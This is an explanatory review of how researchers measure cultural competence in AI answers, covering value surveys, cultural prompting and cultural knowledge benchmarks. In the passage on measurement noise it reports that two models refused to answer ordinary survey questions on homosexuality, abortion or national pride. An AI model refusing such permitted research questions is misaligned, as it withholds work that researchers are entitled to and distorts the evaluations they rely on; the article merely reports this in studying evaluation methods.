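# Measuring whether AI answers are culturally competent or merely generic

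## What cultural competence means for an AI answer

In AI research, cultural competence is a system's ability to give answers that suit people from different cultures. It matters because a single large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) answers people in many countries, and most such models were trained mainly on English-language and Western text. Researchers have tried to measure this ability with value surveys, knowledge tests, and ratings by people who know the culture or by other language models. All of these methods require first deciding what a good answer would look like.

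*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a person from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. A chatbot might advise the person to apologise promptly, own the mistake, explain the fix and keep it short. This is sound advice, but someone in Lagos or Lyon would have received it too. Another reply might claim that Japanese people care about hierarchy above all, so the person must bow deeply and speak of shame. A third might give *otsukaresama deshita* as the Japanese for "I am sorry", when colleagues actually say it to acknowledge each other's work at the end of the day. A better reply might draft a short message around a formal apology such as *mōshiwake arimasen deshita*, and ask how the two normally speak to each other and whether the colleague is also the person's boss.

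The advice that would suit Lagos equally well is a generic answer, because it stays much the same whoever asks, even though the right answer depends on the asker's culture. The answer about bowing and shame is a stereotyped answer, because it treats a common image of a group as true of every member. The mistranslation is wrong. The last reply is a fitted answer. It suits this person, given what they have said, and includes a question or allows for different possibilities where they have not said enough.

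That last condition matters a lot here because the request contains very little information. A cultural cue is anything in a prompt that signals a culture. "From Japan" is an explicit cue because it names the country, while writing in Japanese or calling the colleague Tanaka-san would be an implicit one. Neither kind of cue shows where the office is. The person may work in Toronto and owe the apology, in English, to a Canadian.

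Evaluating the four answers also requires different kinds of evidence. An evaluator can catch the mistranslation with a dictionary. To show that an answer is generic, the evaluator has to compare it with what the same model tells other people, because the text of a single reply doesn't show this. To show that an answer fits, the evaluator needs to know something about the person.

### When the same answer is right

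Many answers should be the same everywhere. An explanation of how a drug acts on the body should not change between Hindi and German, and that doesn't make it generic. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) contrast this with guidance that legitimately varies by country, such as how to assess osteoporosis. American and German-speaking doctors both want to find patients at high risk of fractures, but the American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while the German-speaking countries use a tool that includes bone density, gender, age and about fifty other variables. A patient in Munich who asks how a doctor will assess their risk should therefore get a different answer from a patient in Chicago.

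Nobody has listed which questions should have answers that vary by culture and which should not. Bui and colleagues found no medical benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) that separates the two. Most builders of multilingual medical benchmarks translate the questions and keep the original answer key, so any difference between languages counts as an error. This can penalize suitable answers. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot for Indian women that lost marks for dietary advice suited to India because the advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

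Experts do not agree on the principle either. In a survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, the same researchers found that anthropologists favoured adapting medical answers to culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Any measure of how generic a model is therefore depends on a contested judgement about which questions deserve different answers.

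### From health care to intercultural communication

The phrase "cultural competence" comes from American health and social care. In *Towards a Culturally Competent System of Care*, which concerns services for minority children with severe emotional disturbance, Cross, Bazron and colleagues (1989) defined it as the behaviours, attitudes and policies that together let an agency and its staff work well across cultures. A later literature review, *Why cultural safety rather than cultural competency is required*, counts this definition among the earliest and most cited. Cross and colleagues placed agencies on a six-point continuum: cultural destructiveness, incapacity, blindness, pre-competence, competence and proficiency.

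Cultural blindness, at the midpoint, is a close precursor of the generic answer. A culturally blind agency sincerely believes that all people are the same and that the dominant group's methods will serve everyone equally. Cross and colleagues consider its services nearly useless to all but the most assimilated clients. They cite foster-care rules in many American states that applied to everyone but were based on the nuclear family, which made it hard to license an extended family living in one home.

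Cultural competency training developed a problem much like that of the stereotyped AI answer. Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, complained that it had turned into lists of dos and don'ts for "the Mexican patient". They describe an HIV-positive, recently widowed Mexican man in California who was not bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. The clinicians attributed this to a radically different cultural understanding of the illness. An anthropologist talked to him and found that he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely, but he drove a bus for very low pay, often on late-night shifts, and had no time for the appointments. Kleinman and Benson want clinicians to ask the patient "What do you call this problem?" rather than ask what Mexicans call it. The case implies that the best AI answer for a person may draw very little on their culture,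 and an evaluator who rewards every cultural reference will undervalue such an answer.

Intercultural communication, the study of how people from different cultures deal with one another, supplied more detailed models. Milton Bennett's developmental model of 1986 describes how a person's experience of cultural difference matures. People first deny the difference, then defend their own culture as superior, then minimise the difference by insisting that everyone is alike deep down. Later they accept it, adapt their behaviour to it, and finally integrate several cultural perspectives into their own identity. In 2003, partly in response to costly failures in postings abroad, Christopher Earley and Soon Ang proposed "cultural intelligence". It combines the motivation to engage with other cultures, knowledge of their norms (a group's shared expectations about how to behave in a given situation),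 the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking, and the ability to change one's tone, gestures and manners. Darla Deardorff's process model of 2006 is a cycle. Attitudes such as curiosity and respect help people develop knowledge and skills, which produce inner changes such as empathy and flexibility. These changes lead to effective and appropriate behaviour, and the experience begins the cycle again.

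Psychologists and educators use questionnaires, rating scales and guided reflection to assess people against these models. A questionnaire about motivation or empathy makes little sense for a language model, because it can produce text expressing either on request.

### Awareness, sensitivity and competence

Nejadgholi and colleagues deal with this problem by discarding the parts of the three models that depend on human feeling or motive and keeping the parts that show up in language. For example, they keep Bennett's stage of denial as a type of sentence ("people everywhere are basically the same"), without any claim about a worldview behind it. They use "capability" to mean behaviour that an evaluator can observe in a particular interaction, without implying a lasting trait of the AI model. They sort what remains into three levels.

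Cultural awareness, the level at which the mistranslated apology fails, concerns information. The evaluator checks whether an answer describes practices correctly, avoids inventing customs and distinguishes between groups.

Cultural sensitivity concerns how the first reply is framed. It depends on whether the reply acknowledges difference without making the other culture seem strange, whose perspective it treats as normal, and whether its wording ranks cultures. A statement can meet the standard for cultural awareness and still do harm through its framing. Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example of an AI system stating that Japanese workplaces value formality. This is accurate, but presenting it as a universal rule, without mentioning differences between regions, generations or companies, risks reinforcing a stereotype.

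Cultural competence, in their narrower sense, concerns how a model adapts over several turns of conversation. The evaluator introduces a new cue after the first reply and checks whether later replies use it, revise earlier assumptions, ask for clarification where needed and fix clumsy framing without further prompting. In the apology case, the user might add that the colleague is older but junior in rank, or that everyone in the office goes by first names. A model that then keeps the same formal draft fails, even if the draft was good.

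The taxonomy makes it easier to say what a given test covers. Nejadgholi and colleagues observe that most existing benchmarks test knowledge, and that readers often take a high score as evidence of general cultural capability. Generic answers are harder to classify. They belong loosely under sensitivity, as a case of Bennett's minimisation, but the generic apology advice above contains no false claim, ranks no culture and offends nobody. A rater who checks facts and tone could easily pass it, and would need to ask what the reply left out to notice the problem.

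Nejadgholi and colleagues note a larger limitation. The three source models grew out of workplaces, education and the adjustment of expatriates, so they deal with how to behave among people from another culture. Many chatbot users, however, ask about situations within their own culture. The person apologising is presumably a far better guide to Japanese manners than the chatbot, and wants help with one delicate relationship. The authors think extending the taxonomy to such users would take evaluators with lived experience of the culture and the participation of the communities concerned. They also warn against treating the levels as rigid or mutually exclusive.

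### Proxies for culture

Once the levels are defined, a test still needs something concrete to vary. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. In effect, the researchers let their datasets define it. A dataset about food, or one that compares answers in Arabic and English, measures a proxy, a measurable stand-in for culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues distinguish demographic proxies, which pick out a group (by country, language, religion or age), from semantic proxies, which pick out a subject on which groups differ (such as food, kinship, etiquette or values). A study normally uses both, for instance by asking about the festivals of a particular country.

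They consider this a sensible strategy, and it is hard to see an alternative, since no experiment can vary "culture" itself. But the field relies on few proxies. Most of the 90 studies in their review identified the group by region (37), language (35) or both (17). Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, surveyed over 375 papers and found that the builders of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on conceptual frameworks from social science. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) points out that a benchmark can look cross-cultural while testing only one narrow part of culture, such as answers to a national values questionnaire.

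Language is a popular proxy for culture because every prompt is written in one, whereas users rarely state their health system or beliefs. But Bui and colleagues point out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a patient in Buenos Aires or a health worker in an Oaxacan village. Using country as a proxy has similar problems. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises the benchmark SeaExam for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and the benchmark LLM-GLOBE for treating Arabic as equivalent to "Middle Eastern culture".

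A person's country is a weak predictor of their cultural values. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that used Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework of cultural values. About 80% of the variation in values lay within countries and only about 20% between them. Knowing a stranger's country therefore reduces the typical error in guessing their score on one of these values by only about a tenth (the square root of 0.8 is 0.89). Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries.

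This is strong evidence against inferring a person's values from their nationality. It is weaker evidence about other parts of culture, because the pooled studies relied mostly on questionnaires about values. Things like forms of address, public holidays and the grammar of politeness probably cluster much more tightly by country or language. For the apology, an AI may be able to infer from "Japan" which phrases exist, but not much about how this particular person feels about seniority.

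### Thin and thick description

Much of the dispute about proxies goes back to an older dispute in anthropology and to an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He imagined two boys who rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy parodies the wink, and he may rehearse the parody first. A camera would record the same movement every time. A thin description covers only that movement, while a thick description includes what the boy is doing, such as signalling, mocking or practising.

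Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, made thick description the central task of ethnography. He gives a case from central Morocco in 1912. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen, who then went with an armed party from an allied Berber tribe to seize the robbers' sheep. The two sides negotiated, and Cohen left with part of the flock as the compensation local custom entitled him to. French officers did not believe his account, jailed him as a spy and took the sheep. Everyone could see that Cohen had a flock, but they disagreed about what he had done because the Jewish, Berber and French participants each interpreted it within a different frame.

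Descombes (2002) argues in *A confusion of tongues* that Ryle and Geertz mean slightly different things by "thick description". For Ryle, it is a thin description with adverbial information added, such as "he contracted his eyelid, on purpose, to signal to a friend". For Geertz, the anthropologist never has a thin description to start from, only conflicting interpretations. If Ryle is right, a sufficiently detailed checklist might capture whether an AI answer fits. On Geertz's view, the checklist is itself someone's interpretation, so it matters a great deal who wrote it.

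Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) brought the distinction between thick and thin into AI research in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They ran workshops in which 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India judged AI-generated images of their own cultures. Participants cared about more than accuracy. They drew on their own experience of the social world in the picture and worked out their judgements in conversation with one another. Qadri and colleagues still think thin evaluation suits the observable, physical content of an image, and they cite anthropologists who defend thin description as a baseline. Their evidence concerns pictures, but the distinction also applies to text, and other researchers have since used it to build error taxonomies for written answers.

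In text, a thin error is a mistake that a person can check against a fact or a rule of grammar, such as translating "I am sorry" as *otsukaresama deshita*. A thick error is a mistake of connotation, fit, specificity, register or missing context, and recognizing it requires interpretation. For example, *gomen ne* means "sorry", and Japanese speakers often say it to friends, but saying it to an older colleague after a serious mistake could make things worse.

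If spotting thick errors takes interpretation, even careful raters will sometimes disagree. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) separates agreeing with a reading from judging it well supported. In a story by Karen Blixen, the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the new Jerusalem. One scholar may read this as a sign of her approaching death and another as a gentle joke, and each can still grant that the other has evidence. Hershcovich and colleagues want evaluators to record the two judgements separately, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how reliably scholars can do so.

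### Precision, recall and agreement

A few statistics recur throughout this research. Suppose native raters (people who judge answers about a culture they have lived in) read 100 answers and find 20 of them stereotyped. An automatic detector flags 25 answers, and 15 of those are among the raters' 20. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of stereotyped answers that the detector caught: 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

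F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is 0.67. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A detector that flagged all 100 answers would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, so its F1 would be 0.33, whereas a simple average would be 0.60. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a detector that never flagged anything would be correct on 80 of the 100 answers.

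All of this takes the raters' labels as the truth, so it matters how far raters agree with one another. Raw agreement overstates it, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Say two raters judge whether 100 answers fit the asker, and each says "fits" to half of them. They agree on 90. With labels split evenly, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.80. Now suppose that nearly all the answers fit:

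| | Rater B: fits | Rater B: does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: fits | 89 | 5 |
| Rater A: does not fit | 5 | 1 |

The raters again agree on 90 answers. But each says "fits" 94 times, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or about 0.887. Kappa falls to 0.013 / 0.113, roughly 0.11.

The low kappa is partly a quirk of the formula, and kappa values from datasets with very different mixes of labels are not comparable. But it also reflects real disagreement. Eleven answers drew an objection from at least one rater, but only one drew objections from both. If the study aims to find answers that do not fit, these raters have given hardly any evidence that they can identify the same ones. More cases of the rare label would help, as would reporting agreement on that label separately. A kappa value, high or low, does not show whether a rater was careless or had a different and well-supported reading.

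Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the table, observed disagreement is 0.10. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 200 (188 "fits", 12 "does not fit") differ, which is about 0.113. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10 / 0.113, or about 0.12, almost the same as kappa. Researchers often prefer alpha because it can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. On a five-point scale of fit, with squared distances, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as 1 and one between 1 and 5 counts as 16.

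## Comparing models with value surveys

Social scientists have collected more data on values than on any other part of culture. Since 1981, interviewers for the World Values Survey have asked people in over a hundred countries about religion, family, work and politics. Researchers now ask language models the same questions and compare their answers with those people gave. This comparison needs no native raters because the human answers already exist.

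### From questionnaire to map

Many of these comparisons use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based on ten of the survey's indicators. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much people care about religion, authority and the traditional family. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The ten indicators cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities, and the qualities people want in children.

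In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) set out a procedure that several later studies copied. They tested five versions of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", then gave the question and its scale and allowed only a score or an option in reply. They repeated this for every model except GPT-3 with nine other descriptions of the respondent, such as "typical person" and "world citizen".

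They then standardised each reply against the human data:

standardised answer = (model's answer − human mean) / human standard deviation

The next step turns ten standardised answers into two coordinates. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the answers along which human respondents differ most, and the weights are called loadings. Tao and colleagues fitted the loadings on 393,536 human responses and applied them unchanged to the models, so a model's odd answers cannot distort the map. A fixed rescaling gives the position:

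x (survival to self-expression) = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

y (traditional to secular-rational) = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

They averaged a model's position over the ten wordings, and measured its cultural distance from each of 107 countries and territories in a straight line:

distance = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

When the prompt named no country, all five models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were at a distance of 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, found a similar default in five models that anyone can download.

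The map describes countries much better than individuals. Its axes explain about 71% of the variance between societies, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), but the two components Tao and colleagues fitted to individual responses explain only 39% of the variation. A model could therefore match Jordan's position exactly and still poorly predict what a particular Jordanian values.

### Cultural prompting

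Tao and colleagues also tried an explicit cue they call cultural prompting, which tells the model where the respondent came from, for example "born in Thailand and living in Thailand". In an earlier test on five countries, GPT-3 still misrepresented local values when given such a cue. Tao and colleagues' much larger test, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, was more encouraging. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers moved closer to the human ones for 71% of countries. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

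GPT-4o's default answers were already close to those of Finns, and naming Finland in the prompt increased the distance between them from 0.20 to 2.43. Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra show the same pattern. An average improvement can hide failures like these, so results need to be reported for each country.

Eren and colleagues used a shorter cue, "You are a citizen of" followed by the country, and it reduced the average distance for all five of their models. They also had software rewrite the instruction to minimise the distance, and the best version of this method reduced it more than the handwritten cue did for four of the five. The optimised instructions carried over to countries that the software had not used, but they were tested with the same ten questions, so it's unclear whether they would work with new ones.

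Prompting in the local language, an implicit cue, seems less dependable. Tao and colleagues cite evidence from 14 countries that it does not produce answers in line with national surveys. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) likewise argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model's skill in a language does not necessarily mean it represents the speakers' culture well.

### Why answers cluster near the middle

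In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (April 2025), Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues asked ten models to answer Hofstede's Values Survey Module as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The questionnaire has 24 items and scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. Averaged over the ten models, the scores for all 20 countries were close together, near the middle of almost every scale.

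This makes simple rankings misleading. India had the smallest gap between model and human scores, but only because Indian scores happen to lie near the world average. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore proposed a ratio:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the world average / models' distance from the country

A program that always returned the world average would score about 1 for every country by this formula. The United States scored 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, which means the world average would have been a better guess for them than the models' answers. Bangladesh scored lowest, at 0.59.

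One explanation is that the models have a generic default that naming a country barely changes. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) supports this with results from the cultural map, where country prompts moved answers toward the target country but consistently fell short of it.

Another explanation is that the clustering is an artefact of forced choice. Suppose the average answer to a five-point question is 1.8 in one country and 2.3 in another. A model that has to pick a single whole number should answer 2 for both, and the difference disappears. Hofstede's scoring formula can add to the problem, because it uses differences between answers:

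score = weight 1 × (Q1 − Q2) + weight 2 × (Q3 − Q4) + constant

A model that gives the same answer to all four questions gets a score equal to the constant, whether that answer is "very important" or "of little importance" and whichever country the prompt names.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that a response scale can create or remove an apparent difference in how a model values countries. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in 100% of comparisons. This doesn't show that neutral answers are always evasive, because "no preference" is a sensible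 answer to that question.

More recent evidence favours the artefact explanation. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four 2026 models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. They asked each model to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each option, which lets it distinguish an average answer of 1.8 from one of 2.3. Naming the country cut the average error from 0.49–0.62 to 0.15–0.24. These figures are not comparable with Tao and colleagues' distances because the two maps are scaled differently. The models' spread of countries on each axis was significantly narrower than the survey's in only three of eight cases, two for Claude and one for Qwen.

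I don't think forced choice explains the whole 2025 result, because the United States scored well in the same format, which would be hard to account for if the format were the only cause. Daryani and colleagues also used newer models and a different questionnaire, so the improvement may have several causes. A clean test would put the same questions to the same models in both formats. When the prompt names no country, the default position on the cultural map is well toward the self-expression side, not in the middle.

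### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

Khan and colleagues also tested three assumptions behind survey comparisons. They used five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A model's cultural leaning is stable if it does not depend on details of the test. Khan and colleagues took 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries, reversed the order of the options, and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text. These changes often moved the answers by more than a typical difference between countries, measured as a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

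They looked for the same effect in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote 100 cover letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, producing one version for each pole, such as an individualist and a collectivist letter. The models then rated their preference between the applicants. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of the six dimensions, and changing the number of points on the scale did so on five. Preferences about power distance (how far people accept unequal power) hardly changed. These results are harder to interpret than the survey results because there is no human baseline for the size of the shifts, and people's ratings also depend on the scale and on whether they have to give reasons.

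Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. The researchers divided 65 countries among the five models, had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire for its share, and grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions. They regrouped the countries using every smaller set of dimensions and compared the results with the full grouping. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched it little better than chance, but the score rose above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, when most of the dimensions were included.

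The human data behaved in much the same way, so this problem is not specific to language models. It is still a good reason to distrust any broad claim based on one or two dimensions. The test is also indirect, because it compares groupings of countries and does not check whether a model that agrees with Brazilians about family, for example, also agrees with them about work.

Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a given culture. Khan and colleagues tried a handwritten prompt and an automatically optimised one on the 15 countries. The average distance between model and human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the human populations with the handwritten prompt, and 1.94 times with the optimised one. Even with the optimised prompt, a country's answers were therefore closer, on average, to those of people from another country than to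 those of a model told to imitate it.

This study and those that found gains from cultural prompting measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The cultural map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so errors on separate questions can cancel out, whereas Khan and colleagues compared answers question by question. Part of the gap they found may also come from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, which can fall between points on the scale. They recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and have others try to break the results, but they don't conclude that survey tests are worthless.

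### How much of a score is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the instability. They rebuilt the map from 88 countries with complete data on the ten items and tested 12 models, most of them small. Each model answered under 30 instructions: ten descriptions of the respondent, each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. They also repeated one instruction ten times to measure random variation. For every model and question they calculated:

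noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question, or 42%. Tone alone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.41 map units, slightly more than the 2.39 units between the reported coordinates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Researchers who used a different tone could easily have ranked the models differently.

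This ratio's denominator is the spread between models, not between countries. If all the models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even if that answer were clearly typical of Finland rather than Jordan. The 42% is therefore mainly a reason to doubt fine comparisons between models. The coarse finding still holds, because every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell on the self-expression side.

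Two of the 12 models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality or abortion under any wording, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to rate national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish cultures on the map, and safety training makes models more likely to avoid them.

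Close agreement with human averages can also be misleading. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small models 143 World Values Survey questions. When a version of Mistral explained its reasoning and he sampled many replies, the mean squared difference between its answers and Americans' answers was 0.022, about the same as the difference between two Western countries. When he took only the most probable wording each time, the difference was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

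Libovický then measured how the correlations between answers differ from one population to another. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral setup with the excellent average score gave roughly the right answers to individual questions, but it combined them in ways that people do not, and its distance from the Americans was 1.62.

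A position on the map can also be out of date. When Daryani and colleagues named a country but no year, the models' answers matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

### Questionnaires and concrete situations

Nguyen and Ahmad stress that consistent answers are necessary but not enough. A model might give the same survey answer every time even if that answer is unrelated to how it handles a real request. Even people's questionnaire answers can be only weakly related to their concrete decisions.

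*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re³Culture, a dataset of responses from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. They then picked realistic questions they considered important and distinctive in their own culture, ranked the values that mattered for each question, and wrote an answer. The researchers took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently for a question and checked whether that participant's questionnaire answers put them in the same order. The order matched about 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

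Priorities also changed with the topic, so a single profile cannot capture them. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice, but much less in questions about personal life choices.

The 53% may understate the link somewhat, because a language model sorted the values people named into the questionnaire's categories and will have made some mistakes. The figure is also for individuals, and national averages might predict the average response to a situation better. Still, 53% is only slightly better than guessing, even with people's own questionnaires, and a chatbot that knows only the national average has less information than that.

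One response is to keep the cultural map but change the questions. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) places models on the map by their choices in short scenarios built around the same ten items.

### What a survey score says about an answer

Despite these problems, surveys have large samples designed to represent whole populations, which the other methods in this field mostly lack. The latest wave includes 1,200 people in Czechia and 3,036 in China, whereas the workshops on AI-generated images described earlier involved 37 people from three countries. Surveys also take little effort to run on a model. Tao and colleagues' full test of cultural prompting takes 10,700 very short replies (107 countries, ten questions and ten wordings), and no human has to judge their quality. Because different teams use the same ten items, they can check one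 another's results. *Measuring the Machine* also reports that the human results are stable, with correlations above 0.9 between successive waves on the map's axes.

A survey score can show whose opinions a model's default answers resemble, and whether naming a country moves them closer to the answers people there give. I think the evidence supports broad statements like these if researchers vary the wording and report how much the results change, but it doesn't support claims that one model's answers are slightly more Japanese than another's.

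The survey is much weaker evidence of the quality of a model's answers to users. None of the ten items concerns how to apologise to an older colleague. A model could match Japan's coordinates exactly and still give advice that would suit Lagos equally well, or offer *otsukaresama deshita* as an apology. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter distance on the map does not imply appropriate behaviour in open-ended answers. Tao and colleagues similarly note that people's survey answers correlate with what they do, but that this cannot be assumed of a model's answers.

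A shorter distance is not always better for the user, either. A woman in Amman who wants help with a letter to her landlord gains nothing from a chatbot whose survey answers on abortion match the Jordanian average. If she asks about abortion, a reply that assumes she holds the average opinion could be badly wrong about her. It would also be a stereotyped answer, even though matching the average improves the survey score. A reply that draws on the relevant law and customs and includes a question about her own views would probably serve her better.

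## Testing cultural knowledge with fixed answers

Unlike a value survey, a knowledge test can catch a model that offers *otsukaresama deshita* as an apology, because people who know the culture have already supplied the right answer. Researchers then only have to compare the model's reply with that answer, so they can test a new model on thousands of questions without hiring native raters again. The hardest parts are writing the questions and deciding what counts as correct.

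### From a native writer to a score

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of everyday details that local people know well but rarely write about online. It covers 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. At least two native writers per country each proposed questions on six subjects, including food, family and school. One question was "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" The researchers removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500. They then replaced "your country" with the name of each country, and native speakers translated the questions.

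Five people from each country answered every question. They had to have lived in the country for more than half their lives, except those from North Korea, where few people were available. They could give up to three answers or reply that the question did not apply to their culture. Local reviewers removed nonsensical answers and merged variants such as "sleep" and "go to bed". The answer key lists the resulting answers with the number of votes for each.

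Myung and colleagues score models in two ways. In the short-answer version, a reply is correct if it matches any answer on the list, even one that only one person gave. In the multiple-choice version, only the answer with the most votes is correct, and the wrong options are answers from other countries.

Sixteen models averaged 79% on short-answer questions about the United States in English, but only 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4, the best of them, scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, although both sets of questions were in Korean. Models did better in the local language than in English when the local language had plenty of online text, as Spanish and Chinese do, but they did better in English than in Amharic or Sundanese.

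Human evaluators judged 48% of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypical. GPT-4 frequently answered questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, a famous local dish, whatever the question. A fixed answer key can catch a stereotyped answer like this unless local people gave the same answer.

### Making the questions harder to guess

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is based on people's observations of their own cultures, for example that Singaporeans reserve seats with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned each observation into a four-option question, which the contributor then revised to try to make another AI model fail. Five people who were nationals of the country and had mostly grown up there then chose every option they considered correct. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of them chose the same option. This left 1,227 of 2,486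 questions, covering 45 countries and regions.

The best model scored 88% on the multiple-choice version, close to the human score of 92.4%. But the format allows some guessing. A program that never saw the question and picked the option closest in meaning to the name of the culture got 40% right, compared with 25% for random choice.

The hard version shows the four options one at a time and asks whether each is true or false. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 61.5%, and people scored 92.6%. Some of GPT-4o's drop probably comes from how questions are scored. The worst model scored 21.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing on separate statements, so a question presumably counts as correct only if all four judgements are right. Under that rule, a model that judged 88.6% of statements correctly, with independent mistakes, would score 0.886⁴, or about 62%.

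The way questions were selected also widens the gap between models and people. Question writers tried to make an AI model fail, and a question was kept only if local people largely agreed on the answer.

GPT-4o and its competitors had particular trouble with questions that have several right answers, where even the best models' accuracy was about 20 points lower. For example, when asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, a model may accept chopsticks but reject spoons. This error resembles stereotyping because the model treats the most typical fact about a group as the only one.

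### Harder tests in 2026

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CulturALL* that most earlier benchmarks test isolated trivia, whereas users want help with tasks such as planning a trip. Their 2,610 questions cover 14 languages and 51 countries and regions, and each requires a model to apply cultural facts to a scenario. In one example, a model has to work out which Chinese festival falls in late August, recall what different flowers symbolise, and choose suitable ones. The question writers left out explicit hints, so a model often has to infer the country from cues such as the language, idioms and local institutions.

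If at least two of three 2024 models could answer a draft question, the writers tried to make it harder. They might replace "Hong Kong" with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there, or combine the entry rules for Hong Kong and Bangkok in one question. Lin and colleagues then tested eight models in 15 configurations and removed every question that all 15 answered correctly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.5%. Without search it scored 37.9%, about the same as GPT-5 (37.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (36.7%), while the best openly available model reached 23.7%. Search did not help the Qwen models much. More reasoning raised Gemini's score by five points but made almost no difference to GPT-5's.

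Translating the questions into English lowered Gemini's score by eight points. Lin and colleagues suggest that translation loses cultural nuance. A simpler explanation may be that the Kazakh wording indicates that a question is about Kazakhstan, while the English translation may not indicate any country.

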